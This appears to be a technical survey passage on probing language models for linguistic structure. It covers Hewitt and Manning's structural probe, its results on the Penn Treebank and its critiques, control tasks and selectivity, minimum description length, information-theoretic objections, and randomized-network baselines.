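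Li and Subramani suggest that models keep grammatical features because these restrict which word forms can come next, and gradually replace the identity of the current word with information about its context. They also point out a simpler explanation, that base forms are harder to identify because there are far more of them than inflections. Most of the errors involved rare words. Probes also did almost as well when each word form had a random label, so the early scores for base forms may show only that individual words are still easy to recognise from the vectors.

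Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, studied DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model with 671 billion parameters. They collected about 2,000 pairs of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". They then compared the neighbours of each sentence instead of training probes. If one sentence's vector is closest to that of a second sentence, the vectors of their two partners should also be close to each other. The measure is 1 if the nearest neighbours always match and 0 if they are unrelated.

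For sentences with the same structure, similarity was above 0.7 at every layer when the vectors of the last six tokens were joined end to end. For paraphrases, such as "We must carefully observe the rules" and "The rules must be followed with care", similarity was low in the early layers and high in the central ones, with a clear drop only at the last layer. Two smaller models, Qwen2-7B and Gemma3-12B, gave similar results.

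Acevedo and colleagues say this partly confirms the order found in BERT. Information about meaning emerges later than information about structure, but structure remains prominent long afterwards. The early similarity between sentences with matching structures may also depend heavily on individual words, since a model could recognise many nouns and verbs without analysing the sentence.

They then tested how separate the two kinds of information were. To isolate a sentence's meaning, they averaged the vectors of its translations into six languages. Removing this component from the sentence's vector did not significantly affect its structural similarity to other sentences. Removing the component shared by sentences with the same structure affected the measure of meaning more. In DeepSeek-V3, then, information about structure seems fairly independent of meaning, but information about meaning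 seems less independent of structure.

The transition between levels may also differ from model to model. *Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models* (2025) uses seven probing tasks, from parts of speech to a sentence's position in a text, to estimate the layers where processing moves from one level to the next. In Qwen1.5-14B, resampling the data barely changed the estimates. In Llama-3-70B, the 95 percent intervals were 59 to 60 layers wide, about three quarters of the network. The paper attributes this to a very gradual transition, but intervals that wide could also mean that there is no boundary.

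## The structural probe: recovering parse trees from word vectors

The probes described so far label single words or pairs of words. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) introduced the structural probe, which tests whether a model's word vectors encode the parse tree of a whole sentence.

### Trees as distances

A dependency tree links each word to the word it depends on, called its head. An adjective depends on a noun, for example, and a subject depends on a verb. One word, usually the main verb, has no head and is the root of the tree. The distance between two words in the tree is the number of links on the path between them.

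Words that are close in the text can be far apart in the tree. Stanford NLP's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, an introduction to the method, gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". "Store" comes right before "was", but it is the chef who was out of food, so the tree links "was" directly to "chef".

A complete list of distances is enough to reconstruct the tree, because any two words at distance 1 are linked. If the distances between a model's word vectors matched the distances in the tree, the vectors would contain the tree. Hewitt and Manning hypothesized that the distances would match after applying one linear map, the same for every sentence, that picks out the part of the vectors that encodes syntax. They did not expect the original vectors to match, because those also have to hold information about meaning and much else.

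The map is a matrix $B$ that multiplies each word's representation. If $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the representations of two words, their squared distance after the map is

$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2$$

The model stays frozen, and training adjusts only $B$, to bring these squared distances as close as possible to the distances $d_T$ in trees that linguists have annotated:

$$\min_B \sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|^2} \sum_{i,j} \Big|\, d_T(w_i, w_j) - d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 \,\Big|$$

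The first sum runs over the training sentences and the second over all pairs of words in a sentence. A sentence of $|s|$ words has $|s|^2$ pairs, so dividing by that number keeps long sentences from dominating.

To recover the tree of a new sentence, the software computes the distance between every pair of words and finds the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. It can start from any word and keep adding the shortest link that brings in a new word. This works even if the distances are inexact, as long as they are in the right order.

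The resulting links have no direction. Hewitt and Manning therefore trained a second probe for depth, which is the number of links between a word and the root. This probe learns its own matrix $B$, and the squared length of a word's transformed vector, $\lVert Bh_i \rVert^2$, should equal the word's depth. The deeper of two linked words is the dependent.

### Why the distances are squared

Hewitt and Manning used squared distances because they worked better in practice, and left the reason as an open question. The sentence "the cat sleeps", where "the" depends on "cat" and "cat" depends on "sleeps", illustrates part of the answer. If "sleeps" is at (0, 0), "cat" at (1, 0) and "the" at (1, 1), the squared distance is 1 from "sleeps" to "cat", 1 from "cat" to "the", and $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$ from "sleeps" to "the". These equal the distances in the tree. The squared lengths of the three vectors are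 0, 1 and 2, which equal the words' depths in the tree.

Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) proved in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* that the words of any parse tree can be placed so that the squared distance between two words equals the number of links between them. Their construction puts the root at the origin and every other word one unit from its head, with each step perpendicular to all the others. A path of $m$ links then consists of $m$ perpendicular unit steps, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance between its ends is $m$. A sentence of $n$ words needs $n - 1$ dimensions.

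Ordinary Euclidean distances between word vectors can't always match the distances between words in a parse tree. If a verb has three dependents, each should be at distance 1 from the verb and distance 2 from the other two dependents. Two dependents can meet these conditions only if their vectors lie on exactly opposite sides of the verb's vector, and a third can't be opposite both.

Coenen and colleagues also point out that random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. A network could therefore approximate such a tree by placing each word a random step away from its head, without coordinating the steps across the sentence. This makes the geometry more plausible, but it isn't evidence that BERT builds trees this way. BERT's trees are far from exact. The average squared length of a link should be 1, but in BERT-large it ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5, depending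 on the grammatical relation.

### Results on the Penn Treebank

Hewitt and Manning trained and tested their probes on the Penn Treebank, a collection of annotated *Wall Street Journal* articles. Their main measure was the share of correct links the probe recovered, ignoring direction. They also checked how often the depth probe identified the root.

| Vectors | Links recovered | Root identified |
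|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 89.4% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 88.0% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 86.5% |
| Randomly initialized recurrent layer over word embeddings | 59.8% | 64.4% |
| Average of the sentence's word embeddings, with nearby words weighted more | 51.7% | 54.3% |
| No vectors: each word linked to the next | 48.9% | 2.9% |
| Word embeddings alone | 26.8% | 54.3% |

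The lower rows show that the probe can't learn to parse from every set of useful vectors. Word embeddings alone do worse than a left-to-right chain because they contain no information about each word's position in the sentence. The random recurrent layer is the same size as ELMo's first layer but untrained, so the 17-point difference between them must come from what ELMo learned.

The same rows also provide baselines for BERT-large's 82.5 percent. Almost half of the links in these articles join neighbouring words, and the probe scores nearly 60 percent on a random layer, which has learned nothing about English. Hewitt and Manning found that the trees from that layer were mostly simple deviations from a chain. BERT-large's lead of about 23 points over the random layer is better evidence of learned syntax than its total score.

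For these results, $B$ was a square matrix, which for BERT-large means more than a million weights, but much smaller matrices worked as well. The vectors of ELMo and both sizes of BERT have 768 or 1,024 numbers, and mapping them to more than about 64 to 128 dimensions did not improve the results. The information about trees therefore seems to occupy a small part of the space.

### A parser of the same size

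Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, asked whether the new design was necessary. They compared the structural probe with a simple parser that learns a matrix of the same size and measures distance in the same way. Only the training objective is different. The parser's error is the total distance along the links of the correct tree minus the total for the shortest tree it can find. If the correct tree has a total of 3.4 and the shortest has 3.0, the error is 0.4. Training reduces this error towards zero, so linked words have to end up close together, but the distances between other pairs don't have to match the tree.

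Hall Maudslay and colleagues tested the structural probe and the parser on the last layer of multilingual BERT. The parser recovered more links in seven of nine languages, with a lead of 11.1 points in English. The structural probe did better in all nine languages on another of Hewitt and Manning's measures, the rank correlation between predicted and true distances. But this advantage disappeared when Hall Maudslay and colleagues recomputed the distances from each method's predicted tree, which left the parser ahead by an average of 0.0006.

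Unsurprisingly, each method did best on the measure closest to its own training objective. A linear map may therefore recover more of the tree than a structural probe's score indicates. Hewitt and Manning had said that a more powerful probe would almost certainly parse better, but they wanted to test a strict claim about the distances between all pairs of words. The parser's results support a weaker claim, that a linear map can bring linked words close together.

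### Grammatical nonsense

A probe might infer the links between words from their meanings. "Ate" and "soup" are likely to be verb and object in any sentence that contains both. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) used nonsense sentences like those in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky" to separate syntax from meaning. Readers of the poem can tell that "slithy" describes "toves" without knowing what either word means.

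The probes were trained on ordinary English and tested on sentences in which invented words replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, while the word endings and parse trees stayed the same. The share of links that the parser-style probe recovered fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points across the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. BERT still led the best comparable baseline by 20.4 points.

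One test compared the structural probe's distance correlation on ordinary sentences and on nonsense. On ordinary sentences, BERT scored 0.078 higher than a baseline that always predicts the most common tree for a sentence of that length. On nonsense, this lead fell by 53 percent, to 0.037. RoBERTa's lead fell by 77 percent, and GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 of a baseline that links each word to the next.

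The probes must have relied partly on familiar words. The implications for the models are less clear, because neither the models nor the probes had been trained on the invented words, so some of the drop in performance may come from unfamiliar input. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell drew no conclusion about what BERT knows. They said that a fair test would also train the probes on nonsense, but they had too few invented words to do this.

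They also noted that the probe's task is much simpler than full parsing. A five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees if the links have no direction or type, but more than a billion with directions and the 36 relation types in their annotation scheme.

### Long links and misleading neighbours

*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) examined which links the probes miss, using probes trained on BERT-large, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B and tested on specially constructed sentences. Putting adverbs between subject and verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", made the link much harder to recover. A distance of three words lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points. Links deep in the tree were also difficult to recover, and at a depth of ten the probes did about as well as the raw vectors without any map.

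The probes also failed on simple sentences such as "The mouse by the cat moves", because a noun other than the subject was next to the verb. Stanford NLP's introduction showed a few examples in which the subject and verb stayed close despite several nouns between them. The larger test suggests those examples were not typical.

A word's predictability from its context made little difference to the probes' performance. Diego-Simón and colleagues took this to suggest that the probes should perform better on nonsense than on links between distant words. The Jabberwocky results give reason to doubt this, since even an unexpected real word has familiar grammatical uses that an invented word lacks.

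In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) scored probes separately on each of 42 grammatical relations. Probes did best on relations such as the one between "was" and "sold" in "was sold". They did worst on relations that link a verb to an adverbial clause, such as the one between "burned" and "forgot" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven". The two relations are about equally common in the corpus, so frequency does not explain the gap.

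For BERT-base, three properties accounted for 74 percent of the variation between relations: the average distance between the linked words in the text, the spread of those distances, and the variety of words that serve as heads. The results were similar for four other models. A greater variety of heads made a relation harder to recover, which Vigneaux and colleagues interpret as a limit on how abstractly the models represent syntax. The limit could also lie in the probe, because a single linear map has to fit all the different heads.

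### Other languages

Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020), in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, trained structural probes in 11 languages. The probes recovered 76.8 percent of parse-tree links on average, ranging from 66.3 percent in Chinese to 83.7 percent in Czech. The average was 22 points higher than the better of two baselines. One baseline linked each word to the next, and the other used a copy of the model with random weights in its layers.

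A probe trained on ten of the languages recovered an average of 70.4 percent of the links in the eleventh, so multilingual BERT must encode syntax in partly the same way across languages. The shared encoding reflects more than word order, since probes trained on languages that nearly always put adjectives before nouns did just as well on French adjectives that follow the noun.

Chi and colleagues also subtracted each dependent's mapped vector from its head's. The differences formed clusters that largely matched standard relations such as subject and object, although the probe's training data contained no relation labels.

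### Adding the type and direction of each link

In both "The cat chases the mouse" and "The mouse chases the cat", the verb has links to the two nouns, and the nouns have the same depth. Distances and depths therefore can't show who is chasing whom. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, proposed that the direction from one word's vector to the other's encodes the type of link. Their polar probe adds a second training objective. For two links with difference vectors $s$ and $s'$, it minimizes

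$$\big(\cos(Bs, Bs') - \mathbb{1}[\text{same type}]\big)^2$$

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, so links of the same type should become parallel and links of different types perpendicular. The sign of the cosine shows which word is the head.

The polar probe can't fully meet both objectives. If a noun has two adjectives, two parallel steps of equal length would put both adjectives at the same point, although their distance in the tree is 2. Despite this compromise, the polar probe recovered about as many links as the structural probe.

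The polar probe was much better than the structural probe at telling types of link apart. The chance that two links of the same type were more closely aligned than two of different types was 95 percent with the polar probe, 74 percent with the structural probe and 80 percent with no probe, so the structural probe apparently discards some information about types. The polar probe found both the correct head and the correct type for 70.2 percent of links in BERT-large, 62.9 percent in Llama-2-7B and 60.6 percent in Mistral-7B. BERT may have an advantage because its representation of a word can include information from the words that follow.

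### Building the tree layer by layer

In *Derivational Probing*, Someya, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) combined the structural probe with the cumulative scoring of Tenney and colleagues to find out in which layers different parts of the tree appear. In both sizes of BERT, links within smaller phrases, such as the subject or object, generally appeared in lower layers than links between the main verb and its direct dependents. This suggests that BERT builds trees from the bottom up. However, links within phrases are usually shorter, and Vigneaux and colleagues found that deeper layers are better at long links in general, so the order may partly reflect the length of the links.

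Someya and colleagues also report that the layer at which the main verb's links appear is related to whether BERT prefers the correct verb form in sentences such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes". But BERT-base was right in 984 of 1,000 cases, leaving only 16 failures to compare with the successes.

### Distinctions missing from the training trees

A probe trained on one kind of tree might still pick up distinctions that those trees leave out. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, tested this with three types of question:

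- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

In the standard annotation, the distance between "him" or "he" and the following verb is always 1, but the probes placed the two words farther apart in "him to eat" and closer together in "he ate" than in the first question. This held at most layers of all 13 models tested, which had 1 to 27 billion parameters. The changes were small, about 0.1 to 0.3 on a typical distance of 2 to 3.

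The extra word "to" could explain the increase, but not the decrease. Chen and Chin propose an explanation from phase theory, a branch of Noam Chomsky's linguistics in which the grammar builds a sentence in stages called phases. "He ate" is a full clause with both words in one phase, while a phase boundary separates "him" from "eat" in "him to eat".

Grammatical agreement between "he" and "ate" might also bring the words closer. To rule this out, Chen and Chin left the text unchanged and replaced only the internal vector of the main verb, for example replacing the vector for "expect" with the one for "think". Under phase theory, this should move "him" closer to "eat" and farther from "what", and the reverse replacement should have the opposite effects. All four predictions held in 8 of the 13 models. Chen and Chin have no explanation for the exceptions and call phase theory one possible account.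 There is stronger evidence that the vectors contain more than the annotated distances.

The structural probe experiments did not test whether models use the recovered syntactic information to predict words. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) compared 32 models and found that the accuracy of structural probes did not predict how well a model distinguished grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

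## What a high probe score shows: controls and baselines

A probe can label words correctly because the model's vectors hold the relevant linguistic information, or because the probe learned the task from its training data. Even if the vectors show only which word is at each position, a probe can learn that "dog" is a noun and "ate" is a verb and label both correctly in new sentences, without the model grouping words into nouns and verbs. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from vectors that preserve the whole input.

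Part-of-speech tagging is especially easy to learn by memorizing each word's tag, because most words have the same tag nearly every time they appear. This is why probes already score about 90 percent on BERT's embeddings.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang also trained probes on a control task. For each distinct word, they drew one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and attached it to every occurrence of the word. "Dog" might be labelled a preposition in every sentence, for example. Because the tags are random, a probe can learn the task only by memorising the tag for each word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

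They also made a control task for dependency links, where the real task is to find each word's head. For each distinct word, they chose at random whether every occurrence would link to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last.

The table shows results for the first layer of ELMo. The simplest probe for links was bilinear, meaning it scores pairs of words with a single matrix. The larger probes had a hidden layer of 1,000 numbers between input and output.

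| Task | Probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Parts of speech | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Dependency links | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency links | One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

For parts of speech, the hidden layer added 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the random one, so the linear probe is the better choice. The choice is harder for dependency links, where the hidden layer added 3.3 points on the real task, perhaps because the bilinear probe can't extract everything ELMo encodes about syntax. But the probe with the hidden layer learned random links even better than real ones.

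Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 numbers to 10 lowered the control score for parts of speech to 80.6 and the score on the real task by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which sets some of the numbers to zero at random during training, was the most popular way to limit a probe, but it raised the control score slightly, to 93.4.

A selectivity of 4.5 makes the accuracy of 97.3 weak evidence about ELMo, because the same probe could have scored nearly as well by memorising words. ELMo may still have contributed more than 4.5 of the 97.3 points, since a control score shows how much a probe can memorise, which may be more than it memorised on the real task.

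### Why selectivity reversed the ranking of two layers

Earlier studies had found that ELMo's first layer was better for parts of speech than its second. Hewitt and Liang compared both with an untrained recurrent layer that received ELMo's trained word embeddings. These are the results for the linear probe:

| Vectors | Real tags | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layer | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
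| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

A probe on ELMo's first layer is 0.6 points more accurate than one on the second, but 5.4 points less selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest this is because the first layer is closer to the embeddings, so a probe can identify the word more easily and use its usual tag as a clue. A probe on the second layer can use that clue less and must rely more on what ELMo computed from the context.

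Selectivity also distinguishes the second layer from the untrained layer better than accuracy does. The second layer's selectivity was higher with both probes, while its accuracy was hardly better and, with the larger probe, slightly lower (97.0 against 97.1).

This doesn't prove that the second layer represents parts of speech better. A model's vectors may encode grammar well while also making words easy to identify, and the second property lowers selectivity. The reversal also did not hold for every task. With the bilinear probe for dependency links, the first layer was more accurate (89.7 against 84.5) and slightly more selective (6.7 against 6.2).

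### Description length

Researchers who rely on selectivity still have to choose the size of the probe. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring how much effort it takes to reach a given accuracy. They describe probing as sending a message. Alice and Bob both have the model's vectors, but only Alice has the correct labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible.

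If both had the same trained probe, Alice could use its predictions to shorten the message. A label that the probe gives a probability of $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a label with a probability of 0.5 costs 1 bit and one with a probability of 0.9 costs only 0.15. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe. In the method called the online code, both of them train it as the labels arrive:

1. Alice sends the first 0.1 percent of the labels without a probe. If there are $K$ possible labels, each costs $\log_2 K$ bits.
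2. Alice and Bob each train a probe on those labels, with the same starting weights and procedure, so their probes are identical.
3. Alice uses the probe's predictions to send the next block of labels, which brings the total to 0.2 percent.
4. They train a new probe on all the labels sent so far and repeat the process with larger and larger blocks until Bob has every label.

The total length is

$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{M}\; \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{block } b} \big[-\log_2 q_b(y_j \mid x_j)\big]$$

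where $n_1$ is the number of labels in the first block, $M$ is the number of blocks, and $q_b(y_j \mid x_j)$ is the probability of the correct label $y_j$, given its vector $x_j$, according to the probe trained on all the blocks before block $b$. Nobody actually sends a message. The researcher trains the probes and adds up the bits.

For example, suppose there are 100 labels of four kinds, sent in blocks of 10, 30 and 60. The first block takes 2 bits per label, or 20 bits. If the first probe gives each correct label in the second block a probability of 0.5, that block takes 30 bits. If the second probe gives each correct label in the last block a probability of 0.8, that block takes 19 bits, for a total of 69. With random labels, the probes might learn more slowly and give the correct labels probabilities of only 0.3 and 0.5. The total would then be 132 bits, even if a probe trained on all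 100 labels did equally well on both tasks.

Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo with Hewitt and Liang's control task and a probe with two hidden layers:

| Vectors | Accuracy: real tags | Accuracy: control | Code length: real tags | Code length: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173,000 bits | 302,000 bits |
| First layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96,000 bits | 515,000 bits |
| Second layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115,000 bits | 717,000 bits |

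On the embeddings, the probe was more accurate with random labels than with real ones, but encoding the random labels took many more bits because the probe needed more examples to learn them. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on the embeddings. Accuracy was higher with random labels in eight of them, but the real labels took fewer bits to encode in all ten.

They also tested a second method, the variational code, which includes the length of the probe's own description and removes parts the probe does not need. On the language model's first layer, it shrank the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for random labels. The rule for the real tags was therefore simpler, and it also took fewer examples to learn.

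For the real tags, code length ranks ELMo's first layer above its second, the opposite of the ranking by selectivity. Code length measures how easily a probe can predict the tags by any means, including recognising words, whereas selectivity penalises layers that make words easy to recognise.

The ranking of the first two layers by accuracy depended on the random seed. With one seed, the first layer scored 97.48 and the second 97.31, but with another they scored 97.38 and 97.48. *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposes running a small pilot study and using the observed difference between two probes to estimate how much data a reliable comparison needs. The paper's theoretical margin of error doubles for selectivity, which subtracts the score on a control task. Since the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, selectivity needs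 about four times as much data for the same precision.

### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, questioned whether it makes sense to separate what a model encodes from what a probe learns. They define the aim of probing as estimating mutual information, which is how much a vector $R$ reduces uncertainty about a label $T$:

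$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, before seeing the vector, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards.

BERT's vectors hold exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence itself, provided that different sentences always produce different vectors. BERT computes the vectors from the sentence alone, and processing data can't add information to it, so they can't hold more than the sentence does. Nothing is lost either, because someone with unlimited computing power could work out the sentence from its vectors. The proof doesn't depend on training, so it also applies to an untrained network that gives every sentence different vectors.

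A real probe can only underestimate the mutual information, because any flaw in its predictions adds to the uncertainty. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex it is. They see no difference between a probe that learns the task and one that finds the information in the vectors.

Pimentel and colleagues also criticised control tasks. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same label everywhere, so the task lacks the ambiguity of real language. A lookup table that stores each word's label would solve it as well as possible. People also have to memorise words to learn a language, so Pimentel and colleagues see no reason to prefer probes that are bad at memorising.

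Their alternative is a control function, which changes the vectors instead of the labels. They replaced BERT's vector for each word with a fastText embedding, which is the same in every context, and trained a new probe on it. The reduction in uncertainty from using BERT's vectors instead is called the gain:

$$\mathcal{G} = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R))$$

where $c(R)$ is the replacement vector. For English parts of speech, the uncertainty was 3.61 bits without any vector, 0.39 with fastText and 0.23 with multilingual BERT. BERT's gain was therefore 0.16 bits, about 4 percent of the original uncertainty. Across eleven languages, BERT had a positive gain for parts of speech in only five. For the type of dependency link, where context matters more, it had a gain in all eleven, but the largest was only 12 percent, in English.

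These results are good evidence that part-of-speech tagging is a poor test of what BERT learns about context. The estimated gain was negative in six languages, even though BERT's vectors identify the word and so in theory can't hold less information than a fixed embedding of it. Pimentel and colleagues explain that their probes, trained on limited data, could not learn to extract all the information in the vectors.

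If the sentence already contains all the information, the best reason to keep probing is to measure how easily a probe can extract it from a given set of vectors. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction, but they don't offer one. Description length is one possible measure, since it rises with the number of examples or the size of the probe needed to predict the labels.

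### Are control tasks and control functions equivalent?

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the distinction that Pimentel and colleagues had rejected. They broke down a probe's cross-entropy, which is the average number of bits it needs per label:

$$H(p, q) = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The last term measures how far the probe's probabilities $q$ are from the true probabilities $p$ of the labels given the vector. A probe can have a low cross-entropy because the vectors hold a lot of information, which makes the second term large, or because the probe has learned the task well, which makes the last term small. Hewitt and Liang wanted to separate these two explanations.

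Zhu and Rudzicz then showed that if selectivity is measured with cross-entropy instead of accuracy, both kinds of control estimate the information in the vectors, with errors of almost the same form. Each error is the difference between how well the probe fits the real task and how well it fits the control, plus terms that don't depend on the probe. Under ideal randomisation, the two criteria should therefore favour the same probes.

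The practical evidence for this is weak. Zhu and Rudzicz trained probes with more than 10,000 combinations of settings and measured the rank correlation between selectivity and gain. It was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They considered the agreement high because correlations between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same criterion were just as low, from 0.06 to 0.18. A simpler reading is that all these measures rank probes quite differently.

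Their proof also assumes that the control labels are independent of the vectors. This assumption fails in Hewitt and Liang's control task, because a word determines its label and the vectors usually reveal the word.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found evidence of this problem. They compared ordinary probes with a method that trains a short series of artificial input vectors and places them before the text. The frozen GPT-2 then predicts the label as its next token, so the method needs no added classifier. They tested both methods on trained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights.

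| Method | Trained: real tags | Trained: control | Random: real tags | Random: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Neural network probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

Prompting appears to be the most trustworthy method when judged by the random network, but it was the worst by selectivity. It had the highest score on trained GPT-2, and on the random copy it barely beat the 12.6 percent scored by always choosing the most common tag. Its selectivity was 19.8 points, compared with 40.8 for the linear probe.

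Control accuracy fell sharply for all three methods on the random copy, so it depends on the vectors as well as the probe's ability to memorise. It is still useful for comparing probes on the same vectors, as Hewitt and Liang did with ELMo's first layer, but comparisons between layers or models need more care.

### Randomized networks

A network with random weights is a natural baseline because it has learned nothing about language. Zhang and Bowman found in 2018, as Hewitt and Liang describe, that probes tagged parts of speech almost as well from an untrained recurrent network as from a trained one. The trained network was clearly better only when the probe had less training data. The structural probe scored nearly 60 percent on recovering parse trees from the same kind of baseline.

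Voita and Titov found that trained and random layers differ more clearly in description length than in accuracy. They kept ELMo's embeddings but replaced the weights of the layers above with random ones. For semantic roles, probe accuracy was 91.9 percent on the trained first layer and 84.4 percent on the random one. The description length, which is the number of bits needed to encode the labels, was 212,000 with the trained layer and 365,000 with the random one.

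Random networks can also serve as baselines for tasks that don't suit random labels. Belinkov notes that control tasks work best for properties of single words. In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) therefore chose a different baseline for each task. They used random labels for parts of speech, randomly reset copies of the models for names (which can span several words), and an untrained recurrent network for news topics. These baselines revealed weak results that accuracy alone could have hidden. For example, selectivity was positive at every layer in five of the six languages but not in Igbo, and some layers did worse than the untrained network on news topics in Luganda.

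*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that such comparisons should be routine. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain activity that appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested many small regions of the brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some showed statistically significant results by chance.

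The paper's equivalent of the salmon is a BERT model with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, averaged the vectors for each sentence and trained a simple probe to predict whether the review was positive or negative. The probe did better than chance on sentences it was not trained on. This result is easier to explain than the salmon's, because a random network still gives different words different vectors. The average vector therefore depends on which words a sentence contains, and a probe can learn that some of them are more common in negative reviews.

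To test a result from a trained model, the paper recommends repeating the whole analysis on $B$ randomized copies of the network and calculating

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that score at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

A small p-value means that random copies of the network rarely do as well as the trained one. For example, if 3 of 100 random copies match or beat it, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

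The researchers applied the test to three kinds of probe, with 100 random copies each:

- **Sentiment:** With 1,000 sentences from film reviews, probes on every layer of trained BERT did much better than guessing. None of the layers differed significantly from the random copies, although the later layers showed a growing advantage.
- **Parts of speech:** With 500 sentences, only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the random copies.
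- **Geography:** Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the vectors for their names in Pythia-160m, a small generative model. The embeddings alone explained about 45 percent of the variation. Random layers on top of the trained embeddings reduced this to about 38 percent by the last layer, while the trained layers did significantly better than that by the end.

In the geography test, most of the apparent map of the world inside the model was already in the embeddings. The later layers add to it, but much less than they appear to when the probe's score is compared with random guessing.

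The sentiment test may have missed a real difference, because 1,000 sentences is a small sample for vectors of 768 numbers, so the result does not show that trained BERT has learned nothing about sentiment. According to the paper, the outer layers do contain information about parts of speech, but much of it comes from the words themselves and would remain if the layers were random.

What the test shows also depends on which weights the researcher randomizes. Randomizing the whole network shows whether training helped at all, while keeping the trained embeddings shows what the trained layers above them added. Hewitt and Liang found random labels easier to learn from an untrained layer than from ELMo, while Li and colleagues found them much harder to learn from a random GPT-2. Only Hewitt and Liang's baseline kept trained word embeddings, which may explain the difference.

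### Controls in a study from 2026

Researchers now adapt control tasks to questions that have little to do with grammar. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They took the vector at each step of the written reasoning and inserted it into a second run, in which the same model had to answer immediately. They labelled the vector "recovering" if the second run then gave the correct answer, and "failed" otherwise. They trained linear probes to predict this label from the vector alone, on 25 reasoning tasks.

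The probes' average ROC-AUC was 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. But vectors from early in the reasoning are more likely to be recovering, so a probe could score well just by detecting a vector's position in the reasoning.

Mehrafarin and Konstas designed two controls for this shortcut. The first gives all vectors at the same position the same random label, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the position. The second shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position, so each position keeps its true success rate but the labels no longer show which vectors were recovering.

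| Probe labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Random label for each position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The second control is the more direct test because it lets the probe use the shortcut, position. That shortcut gives scores only slightly above 0.5, so it explains little of the probes' success. The real labels also gave better results than the shuffled ones for all 50 combinations of model and task, although the difference was just 0.042 for Qwen on questions about what caused an event, where the probe scored only 0.524.

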